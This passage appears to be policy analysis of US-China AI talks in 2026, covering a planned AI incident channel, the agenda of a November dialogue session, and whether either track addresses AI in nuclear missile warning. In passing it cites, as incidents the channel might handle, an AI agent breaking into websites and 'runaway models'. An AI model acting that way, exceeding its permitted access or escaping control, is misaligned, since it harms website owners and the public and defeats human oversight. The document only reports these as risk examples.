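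The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the channel to deal with civilian incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into websites or a cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Sisson told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command, word should quickly reach both countries' leaders. But the channel would help only after something had gone wrong, and it would not limit what software may do before a launch decision.

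China could agree to report faults in the AI it uses for missile warning, but that would mean telling a rival when its warning system was unreliable. Secrecy would explain a refusal well, so a refusal would be little evidence for or against a hedge. Even if China agreed, it might not report faults during a crisis. Carla Freeman, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University quoted in The Straits Times, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls on an existing military hotline during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. For the same reason, she might doubt Jiang's proposal for a dedicated military hotline on AI incidents.

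#### The November session

The agenda for the next session was also largely civilian. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, named three likely topics after speaking to people close to the Chinese negotiators:

- how to classify AI risks by type and severity
- which incidents each side must report, and how quickly
- how to bring more countries into the discussion

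A scheme for grading risks could eventually cover early warning, but the account's examples were runaway models, threats to public safety and deepfakes.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could include military decision support, though he didn't say so. He later said the Shenzhen summit had produced a broader understanding on military AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it.

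Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that the two governments had set the session for 27 November and that preparations were still under way within the trade consultations. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still treated the session as upcoming and suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Whether the session took place remains unconfirmed. Judging by the known agenda, neither the dialogue nor the incident channel has taken up AI in nuclear warning, force management, targeting or option generation.

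Military talks would suit those tasks better. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and that a maritime safety group met in Shanghai later that month. It also lists nuclear risk reduction among the subjects of a joint statement by Trump, Xi and Putin, but doesn't mention AI in connection with it. In early December Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, where either could have raised a promise about missile warnings without waiting for the trade officials.
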